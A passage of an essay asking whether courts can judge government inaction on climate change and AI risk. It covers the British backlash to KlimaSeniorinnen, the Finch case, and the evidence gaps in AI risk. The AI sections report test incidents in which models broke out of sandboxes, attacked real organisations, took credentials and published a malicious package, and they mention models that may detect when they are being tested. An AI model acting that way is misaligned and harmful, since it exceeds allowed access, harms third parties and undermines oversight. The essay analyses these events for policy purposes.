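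The two pledges are separate. The climate pledge concerns an Act of the British Parliament, and leaving the Convention would not remove the net zero target because Strasbourg did not create it. The pledges are still legally connected, because if Parliament repealed the Act while Britain stayed in the Convention, the country would lose the budgets and targets that Simor relied on, and campaigners would have a much stronger case under KlimaSeniorinnen. Since Coutinho spoke, the party has also come to reject the net zero aim itself, as well as the Court's authority over it.

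The Labour government wants to stay in the Convention but change how judges apply it. In a written answer for the Foreign Office on 6 November (UK Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026), Lord Wood of Anfield gave illegal and mass migration and the deportation of foreign offenders as reasons, and did not mention climate change. *Requalifying Article 8* (Rowe, 2026) describes the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill as the third attempt by a British government to change directly how judges interpret Article 8, after efforts in 2012 and 2014. KlimaSeniorinnen also rests on Article 8, but the bill would not address concerns about climate rulings.

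Other European governments have shared these priorities. Nine heads of state and government published an open letter in May 2025 criticising the Court's approach to migration, and 27 states followed with a declaration that December. On 15 May 2026 all 46 members of the Council of Europe adopted a political declaration in Chișinău, Moldova. According to Lord Wood's answer, this declaration sets out how courts should apply the Convention to migration and deportation, and should help to "reset and clarify" the approach to Article 8 and to Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

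Jha (2026) points out in *Soft Words, Hard Borders* that the Chișinău Declaration changes nothing in strictly legal terms, since it creates no obligations and does not amend the Convention. It is still a collective message from governments to judges about how to read a treaty. Eicke had complained that the Court ignored what the states wanted, and in the declaration they told the Court what they wanted, mainly on migration. The pressure continued into the autumn. Euronews' *Council of Europe chief warns against eroding migrant human rights* (2026) reports that in November the Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, warned governments against sidelining human rights in their migration crackdown.

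Climate seems to account for only a small part of the British pressure on the Convention, though nobody can say exactly how much. British governments were trying to narrow Article 8 in immigration cases a decade before KlimaSeniorinnen, and migration has dominated the proposals for reform since. The climate judgment gave those who already wanted to leave the Convention a new example, which may appeal to voters who care more about energy bills than about asylum. There is little reason to think either party would now support the Convention if the Swiss women had lost.

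### Plan B Earth and Finch

British judges faced the question before Strasbourg did. In 2021 the charity Plan B Earth asked the High Court for permission to challenge the government's climate policies as a whole. It relied on the Climate Change Act and on the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets British courts apply Convention rights. A judge gives permission if the claimant has an arguable case. Mr Justice Bourne refused it, and the Court of Appeal later did too.

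Bourne thought the court was not equipped to deal with the subject and risked stepping outside its proper role. He did not refer to the IPCC's reports. Sumption told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the claim had failed essentially because nothing in Strasbourg's case law supported it, and that after KlimaSeniorinnen such claims would have to revive. The judgment removed that obstacle, but not Bourne's worry about the limits of his role, which does not depend on Strasbourg's decisions. In October 2024 the High Court dismissed a challenge by Friends of the Earth and two individuals to the government's programme for adapting to climate change, even though they relied partly on KlimaSeniorinnen.

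Claimants have done better when they relied on specific duties that Parliament had created. By the time of the committee hearing, courts had twice found that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets fell short of what the Climate Change Act required. Those cases also concerned national policy as a whole, so breadth alone does not explain why Plan B Earth lost. A hostile article in The Spectator calls the more recent ruling unfortunate but accepts that it was "at least based on British law, which can be changed by parliament".

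The Supreme Court's decision in *Finch*, in June 2024, concerned a single project. Surrey County Council had granted planning permission for oil wells after an assessment that counted emissions from the site but not from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, argued that the rules on environmental impact assessment required the council to count both. The justices agreed with her by three votes to two and quashed the permission.

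The majority acknowledged that planning is political, and that economic and social considerations will often outweigh environmental ones. They thought this made full information more important, because an assessment lets the public take part in the decision. The council could still approve the wells after counting the emissions.

*Finch* was therefore easier to defend constitutionally than *KlimaSeniorinnen*, whatever its effect on the oil industry. The duty came from planning rules that British lawmakers could amend. The justices did not have to decide how much oil the country should produce or how quickly it should stop, or estimate Surrey's share of the world's remaining emissions. Sumption's argument about compromise hardly applies, since a council can make whatever compromise it likes once it has the emissions figures.

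The two dissenting justices still saw a constitutional problem. They thought emissions from burning the fuel were a matter of national policy for central government, not for a local planning authority. They had a point, because a county council cannot sensibly judge whether oil from Surrey would replace imports. Requiring an assessment can also delay a project for years, which may end it. But a government that shares these concerns can take the decision itself or change the rules.

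The case of the Rosebank oilfield, off Shetland, suggests how this works. In January 2025 a Scottish judge applied *Finch* and held that ministers had approved the field unlawfully, because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning its oil and gas. The judge left ministers to decide again. By November 2026 Labour MPs were divided over the field, so the argument had returned to politics, with more information about what approval would mean.

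This kind of case is much less useful against inaction. Someone must apply to drill before a council has to assess anything, so a government that fails to insulate homes or regulate a new technology never triggers the procedure. The Climate Change Act fills some of that gap by requiring ministers to plan, but the Conservatives now propose to repeal it. Parliament can change the law, which answers the democratic objection to rulings under a statute but also means that the protection lasts only as long as a majority wants it.

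### The cost of an unpopular ruling

The British reaction is evidence that a climate ruling can have harmful effects outside climate policy. If KlimaSeniorinnen made withdrawal from the Convention even slightly more likely, it put at risk the protection of everyone in the country who relies on the Convention, including prisoners, patients and journalists with no connection to climate policy. Campaigners deciding whether to bring the next case should take that risk seriously, particularly if the likely gain is another declaration that a government can satisfy on paper.

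Headlines make this damage easy to overestimate. Most of the reaction came from politicians and newspapers, and YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?* found the public opposed to withdrawal by 46% to 29%. The effect of one climate judgment is also hard to separate from that of years of argument about asylum. Some of the anger in April 2024 was about a duty that, on Simor's account, British law already met.

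The backlash also does not show that the judges were wrong. Governments and voters often resent rulings that protect people they dislike, and a court that avoided every such ruling would be of little use to minorities. Cherry made this point to Sumption at the hearing, saying that gay people would not have won equal rights if the majority had decided. Sumption agreed that the Convention sometimes overrides national parliaments, and said that the persecution of gay people fell within any ordinary reading of a right to privacy. His objection to the climate ruling therefore depends on what Article 8 means and who should set targets, and it would be equally strong if the ruling had been popular.

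## Is AI risk too uncertain for a court?

In the Swiss case, the Strasbourg judges could rely on a scientific summary that governments had accepted, an aim that states had agreed on, emissions counted in tonnes, and a target that Switzerland had set itself and missed. Someone suing a European government for doing too little about AI would have much less to rely on. That strengthens the objection from competence, though how much depends on which danger the claim concerns.

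### What stands in for the IPCC

Government delegates must approve every line of an IPCC summary for policymakers before it is published. This process is slow and sometimes weakens the text, but it is very useful to a judge, because a government can hardly tell a court that a sentence it approved is wrong.

AI has two younger counterparts. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. About thirty governments named members to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had the final say over the text. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and, according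 to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

Independence probably makes both reports franker than an IPCC summary. It also lets a government tell a court that it never agreed with them.

Assessments of AI risk contain less that a judge could adopt as a finding than the IPCC's reports do. The IPCC can estimate how much carbon dioxide the world may still emit for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The evidence on harms that have already happened, such as fraud with cloned voices, is much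 firmer.

This may change. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the Dutch Supreme Court relied on its figures in *Urgenda* 29 years later. The UN panel published its first report five months ago. Introducing it, the UN said that governments were making consequential decisions about AI "under great uncertainty", which is as much a problem for ministers as for judges. Ministers can at least hire people to reduce that uncertainty. The British government's AI Security Institute tests new models, while the Strasbourg Court has no staff to do this. But many of the 46 member states have no such institute either, and their ministers may know little more about AI than their judges do.

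### No 1.5°C and no tonnes

In 1992 states promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining what was dangerous. They did not agree on a limit, 2°C, until 2010, and claimants started winning cases about national targets only after that. AI policy is still at the earlier stage. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic harm, but they did not say what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable.

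In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work out at what point the risks from AI become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris the following February. The Paris summit ended without any. This is the closest AI policy has come to a missed target, but the governments had promised only to discuss a limit. In February 2025, the Swiss Federal Council asked officials for a draft law on AI by the end of 2026. Missing that deadline would embarrass the government, but a court could not use the delay to judge how much danger the public faced.

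Judges would also need something to measure. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, uses the amount of computing that goes into training a model. If it exceeds 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion), the Act presumes that the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Computing is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years, and soon afterwards a company could train an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

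Testing what a model can do is more informative, but the results are harder to trust. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists two limitations that would trouble a court. Models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Regulators faced the first problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner whenever they detected an emissions test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, but they knew which gas to look for, while someone testing an AI model must first guess which abilities might be dangerous.

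### Harm that is "not merely speculative"

The Court set out a test for future harm in paragraph 614 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* (published in AmbienteDiritto, 2024). In older cases about access to a court under Article 6, including the two on Swiss nuclear plants, the judges had looked for an imminent danger. They relaxed this for climate change, saying that a court should not turn people away only because the harm they fear is distant if, without action by the authorities, that harm is "not merely speculative but real and highly probable".

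The test helps to decide only who gets a hearing. The judges tied it to the special features of climate change, so another court would have to choose to extend it to AI. Claimants would also need an existing law to enforce, since Article 6 gives nobody a right to make parliament pass a new one. In a country with no law on advanced AI, a claimant might therefore fail before the judges considered how probable the harm was.

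"AI risk" also covers dangers backed by very different evidence, and some of the harm has already happened. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

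The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model put a malicious software package on a public registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

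These harms are not speculative, but most human rights complaints need a person whose life, health or privacy has suffered. Privacy is the most likely route. In 2008 the Strasbourg Court held that Finland had breached Article 8 because a public hospital had failed to keep a nurse's medical records from her colleagues. If the rows in that database had been medical records, and a European state had let companies run such tests without safeguards, the patients would have a fairly conventional complaint.

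The British government's AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and deliberately gave the model internet access, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Someone seriously harmed by one of these actions might not need to rely on a positive obligation, because a public body ran the test. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

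Even these facts took time to settle. On 30 July Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). A month later, Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It then found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A court that heard evidence in early August would have had the wrong number of incidents and a diagnosis that the company was about to revise, but it could still have seen that nobody had properly checked whether the test machines were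 online.

People also misuse AI on purpose. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. More attacks of this kind are highly probable in the ordinary sense of the words. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons. This is enough to show that the danger is real, but not that an attack is highly probable, and outsiders would find the evidence hard to check.

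Claimants worried about misuse would therefore have a reasonable argument for a hearing, at least over cyberattacks, but they might well lose even if they got one. In the 2025 case about Russian interference in British elections, the Strasbourg Court gave the government a wide margin and found it enough that the government had responded at all. Most European governments could point to a cybercrime law and a national security agency as evidence of a response.

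### Losing control

Experts disagree most about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Several groups have tried to measure this disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It then had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI debate for eight weeks.

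| Who answered | Question about AI | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | Chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Chance of human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Chance of human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
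| Worried group, after the debate | Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, after the debate | Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The two groups still differed by a factor of more than 160 when the debate ended. The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. Their median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI by any route, although the first risk is part of the second and so cannot be more likely. This could happen because different people answered the two questions, but that does not make either figure more reliable.

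All these figures predate the large AI advances of the past two years, and the same people might answer differently now. But the age of the figures doesn't explain the spread, because the worried and sceptical groups had the same evidence.

Very few of these medians would count as "highly probable", and even 20% would be hard to describe that way. Yet if engineers put the chance of a dam bursting above a town at 5%, no court would dismiss the danger as speculative. German judges have said that the graver the harm, the less probable it has to be, and the Strasbourg Court also mentioned severity and irreversibility in paragraph 614, so a later court might accept a lower probability for a worse outcome. But the engineers' figure would be based on the records of other dams, whereas the AI figures are opinions about something that has never happened.

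The evidence is better for models that companies have already built, but it comes mostly from those companies. Anthropic's risk report, for example, is 186 pages long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the test incidents led the company to raise one risk rating from "very low" to "low". That rating covers the risk that its models might tamper with the systems or decisions of organisations that use them. It depends on a chain of judgements, including that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", which Anthropic supports partly with its experience of earlier models. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude, which a judge would presumably treat with some caution.

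Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe was low for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

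Both sides in a lawsuit could use this assessment. A government would quote its conclusion that the risk is low, and the claimants would quote the reason, which is that the models are weak, because the risk will not stay low as they improve. The Strasbourg judges were able to settle the matter of Swiss climate law by reading, but a judge could not easily do so here because even the outside experts had seen too little to be confident.

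METR had far more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Courts are used to deciding whether a party has exceeded a limit it set for itself. But a company set this threshold, and a government would not breach its own law if the company's models crossed it.

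A claim about losing control of AI would still have a better foundation than the one about CERN's collider, because AI researchers can explain how the disaster might happen, and the test incidents are small examples of models doing harm nobody asked for. This makes the danger coherent enough to justify requiring a government to study it, but it doesn't give a court the probability that paragraph 614 appears to require.

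### What Europe's AI laws add

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court used commitments that states had made in the climate treaties to fill gaps in the Convention's wording. Two European texts could begin to serve the same purpose for AI. The first is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom and Switzerland have signed it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The Court can still be guided by a treaty that the defendant state has not ratified, as it was in a 2008 case about Turkish trade unions.

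In its handbook *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, the Council of Europe expects the Court to apply human rights law to AI. It advises that positive obligations may already require states to assess the risks of AI systems and consider measures against them. It also recalls the Court's warning, in a 2008 case about British police keeping people's DNA, that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. That would apply more obviously to Britain or France than to Moldova.

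The AI treaty requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium. The word "assess" matters because a court could find that a government had made no assessment, but would have little basis for saying its answer was wrong. The treaty largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. After the incidents of 2026, that exemption looks more important than its drafters may have expected.

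The second text, the EU's AI Act, is much more specific. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A company whose model poses a systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on most high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August of that year to December 2027.

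The Act makes it difficult for an EU government to argue that loss of control is merely speculative. Its preamble mentions the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human intentions. A voluntary code of practice under the Act lists loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments have therefore accepted, in a binding law and its accompanying code, that companies should guard against the danger. But they have not said how much of it is acceptable, and the code leaves each company to set that level for its own models. In the Paris Agreement, by contrast, governments agreed on a temperature limit themselves.

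The Act also gives claimants no easy defendant. The Commission, not national governments, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg. Individuals also struggle to bring cases in the EU's own courts. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed a case by families who wanted a stricter EU climate target, because its rules require a claimant to be affected differently from everyone else. That would be very hard to show for a danger to all of humanity.

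### Precaution in which direction?

Supporters of a duty to regulate can answer, citing the precautionary principle, that these objections demand too much certainty, because proof of an irreversible catastrophe comes only after it has happened. Secretary-General António Guterres likewise told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the scientific panel's report (UN, 2026). Druzin and colleagues argue from the general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero.

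A risk above zero is too low a bar, since the woman who sued over the collider could have claimed that much. But serious expert concern, recognition in EU law and some early incidents together amount to considerably more. Precaution is a convincing answer to a government's claim that it need not act until the experts agree.

Precaution gives a government less guidance on AI than on climate change. Cutting emissions is clearly the safer direction, because each tonne a country doesn't emit reduces the danger a little. With AI, the same measure can reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Keeping it from the public denies it to criminals, but also to the engineers who would use it to repair hospital systems before the criminals found another way in. Releasing it helps both groups. A judge who orders the government to take precautions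 hasn't told it whether to withhold the model or release it.

Testing raises the same difficulty. Giving a model real internet access makes a test more realistic, so officials learn more about what the model might do after release, but it also makes incidents like the one in the British institute's test possible. Anthropic has reasonably called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A court could not answer that question by citing the precautionary principle.

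Defenders of the courts reply that judges need not choose the measures, and in climate cases they usually don't. Verfassungsblog reports that in a later Austrian case, *Fliegenschnee*, the Strasbourg Court held that the Convention gives no right to a particular set of measures, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. A court could take the same approach to AI and require only that the government have a serious policy. In climate cases, however, a court can check whether the policy's figures are consistent with reaching carbon neutrality. Without a similar benchmark for AI, a government with any AI policy can say that it has taken precautions, and a court that thinks them too weak would have to decide for itself how much risk the country should accept.

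## Do speed, secrecy and rivalry strengthen the case against courts?

If governments agreed on how much AI risk to accept, as they once agreed on a temperature limit, judges would have a standard. But they would have to apply it to a technology that changes within months, using evidence that companies hold, in a field that ministers increasingly treat as a matter of national security. These difficulties seem to favour leaving AI to politicians, though some of them are also reasons to doubt politicians.

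### Seven years in court

KlimaSeniorinnen took almost seven and a half years from the women's petition to the judgment. The case spent more than three of those years in Strasbourg, even though the Court had given it priority. The Committee of Ministers is still supervising the judgment's execution.

AI changes much faster. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These scores don't measure danger, but a judge who heard expert evidence about the limits of AI in July 2025 would have needed updated evidence a year later.

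| Process | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| KlimaSeniorinnen, petition to judgment | November 2016 | April 2024 | 7.4 |
| The Strasbourg stage alone | November 2020 | April 2024 | 3.4 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the power to fine makers of general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| FrontierMath's hardest tier, from about 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 | September 2026 | 1.2 |

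The evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the pace stayed at 1.9, the 3.4 years that the Swiss case spent in Strasbourg would cover about 6.4 years of progress at the old rate, with 3.7 and 9.8 years as the low and high estimates. The pace may not hold, but it could also increase, because by METR's guess AI itself was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

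A court order about particular AI models would be out of date almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the Grand Chamber heard the Swiss case in March 2023. If the case had been about safeguards for GPT-4, rival companies would have caught up with that model by the time the judges delivered their judgment. A climate target lasts longer, because a tonne of carbon dioxide will do the same harm in 2030 as it does today.

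Legislatures are slow too. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the draft had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. That took longer than the Swiss case spent in Strasbourg. But the Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for the most powerful models without repeating the legislative process, whereas a court must wait for another case. A good regulator is faster than either a court or a parliament. That comparison is less useful when the complaint is that the state has never set up a regulator, because there may then be no faster body to act instead of the court.

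Courts can also act quickly. In 2019 the British courts took only 27 days from the order suspending Parliament to the Supreme Court's ruling that the suspension was unlawful. The Strasbourg Court can tell a state not to act while a case is pending if somebody faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and it uses this power mostly to delay deportations. But the judges in the British case had no scientific evidence to assess. A judge who ruled on the safety of a new AI model in four weeks would be relying on whatever the parties' experts could assemble in that time, and the loss of competence would offset much of the benefit of speed.

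### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905 a city council could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but it had no reason to expect smog. Sixty years later the risk of smog was clear, but a ban would have been much harder because half the city's residents drove to work.

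Courts tend to hear cases late, because claimants have to show harm or at least a well-founded risk of it. The climate cases reached judges after a century of building power stations and motorways, when the evidence was excellent and the remedy expensive. A case about advanced AI would come much earlier, when a government could still change course fairly cheaply but the experts disagree. The objection that courts lack competence is therefore strongest when a ruling could do the most good.

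Waiting for better evidence also has consequences, because some decisions cannot be reversed. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can copy and run it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that such models are difficult to control after release, and lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British law. If a dangerous model comes out in 2027 and thousands of people copy it, a court judgment in 2030 cannot recall it.

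Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That counts against a detailed constitutional ruling on AI, which a parliament may be unable to amend if the judges are wrong. It also counts against a government that lets companies make irreversible choices before anyone has looked at them. A court that followed this advice would be cautious about what it ordered, but would not necessarily wait to intervene.

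### Evidence that companies hold

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data for eleven weeks. Even so, Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers cannot check the findings themselves.

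Courts have an advantage over METR, which saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, because a judge can order a company to produce documents and punish it for refusing. Judges also know how to protect trade secrets, for example by letting only lawyers and independent experts read certain files. But on Anthropic's explanation, a public judgment that described the evidence of danger might help competitors build more dangerous models. Disclosure might also settle less than the claimants hoped. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

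The main difficulty in a case against a state is that the state may not have the evidence. The Swiss government collected its own emissions data, but the British government sees unreleased AI models only because companies let it. Its AI Security Institute has no legal right to test them or to be told about incidents, as the Commons committee complained. A minister could truthfully tell a judge that the relevant files were held by companies in California. Some national courts can demand documents from outsiders to a case, but their reach over foreign companies is limited, and the Strasbourg Court cannot compel a company at all.

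The claimants could reply that the state ought to have obtained the information. The closest precedent is *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), a case brought by a former soldier who took part in chemical weapons tests at Porton Down in the 1960s. The Strasbourg Court found that Britain had breached Article 8 because it gave him no effective way to learn what risks he had run. Britain already held the relevant records, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover information that a government had never asked for. The majority in *KlimaSeniorinnen* did something similar when it faulted Switzerland for having no carbon budget.

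The excuse is also weaker if the government could give itself the power to investigate. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Enforcing this power against an American company would be harder than legislating for it. But a government that thinks it can create such a power can hardly argue that it cannot get the evidence.

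### When ministers invoke national security

Judges defer to governments most on defence and foreign policy, where they seldom see the intelligence and cannot negotiate with other countries. In 1987 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected complaints that the government was failing to protect people from American chemical weapons stored in the country. It held that the state breaches its duty to protect life only if it has done nothing or its measures are completely inadequate, and that the government has especially wide discretion in defence. In 2008 the US Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, which can injure whales, largely because senior officers said the training was essential.

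Governments now describe AI in the same terms. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called it "a question of national security". The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was due to call AI the biggest security challenge of the decade, according to *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* (Turner). In the United States, President Trump wants rapid development to keep the country ahead of China.

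Some of this language is well founded, since AI can help people carry out cyberattacks. But governments also use it loosely. On 24 April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, according to the American law firm Proskauer (2026). The Act addresses discrimination by algorithms, for instance by requiring employers to assess the effects of the systems they use. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a senior department official nevertheless claimed the Act threatened "national and economic security". If judges deferred whenever a government used that phrase, they would have to stay out of AI almost entirely.

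Speed, secrecy and rivalry don't usually justify excluding courts entirely. Britain lost *Roche* at the European Court of Human Rights even though the case concerned Porton Down, a defence laboratory. In 1987, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court kept a minimum requirement even for chemical weapons, under which a government that had done nothing at all would have been in breach.

Ministers' warnings about national security can also help claimants, because a state's duty to protect people depends partly on what the authorities knew. Narayan said in the same speech that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like the one on Australia's healthcare system. A minister who has said this in public would struggle to dismiss the danger as speculative. The government would have a better defence in pointing to its response, as it did successfully over Russian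 interference in elections. On cyberattacks, it could cite its use of advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

International rivalry raises the different objection that one country's rules may achieve nothing. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most capable models, because American and Chinese companies develop most of them and might withhold their products from Britain (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). Such a law was "not something any one country could pass", in the words quoted in Constantin's (2026) headline.

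Switzerland lost in Strasbourg despite its tiny share of world emissions, but a Swiss cut in emissions helps a little even if no other country follows. By contrast, a British testing law might make no model safer, and it could deny British hospitals the best tools for repairing their software. The Court asks whether a measure had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and on that test Reynolds has a reasonable argument. But the argument applies to rules for foreign developers, not to everything a government might do. For example, Britain could require its public services to check AI systems before using them, whatever happens in China.

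Rivalry also limits what a win in Strasbourg could achieve, because the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, are not parties to the Convention.

### Deadlock, or ordinary politics?

Defenders of the climate rulings often argue that judges had to step in because politics had failed. For AI, the argument depends on whether politicians are unable to act or are still making up their minds. In Britain, in late 2026, they were certainly busy:

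- On 8 September, the government declined to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).
- The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard Lord Sumption on the Swiss case two years earlier, called for a comprehensive AI law. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators.
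- On 18 November, the Commons business committee published its list of ten gaps.
- On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). He wants the G20 countries to agree on safeguards at a summit in November 2027, and put that ahead of a British law.

A judge could hardly describe this as a blocked political process. Members of three parties sit on the business committee, newspapers cover the subject, and ministers have to defend their position on television. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, but disagreement within a government is not a constitutional failure. On Waldron's theory, the refusal to require testing also deserves more respect than neglect would, because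 a minister considered the question and gave reasons that voters can reject.

This activity has still not produced a law. Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there is still no timetable for a bill. Burnham accepted that the technology might force governments to act before the summit. British judges rightly do not enforce manifestos, since voters can punish a broken promise at the next election. But if the same debate is still going on in 2029, with more capable models and no statute, the inaction will look much more like the failure that campaigners describe.

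The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger rules, but it rightly says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. That supports the objection from legitimacy, and it comes from critics of the government's inaction. Yet the first gap on the committee's list is that nobody, including the government, has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

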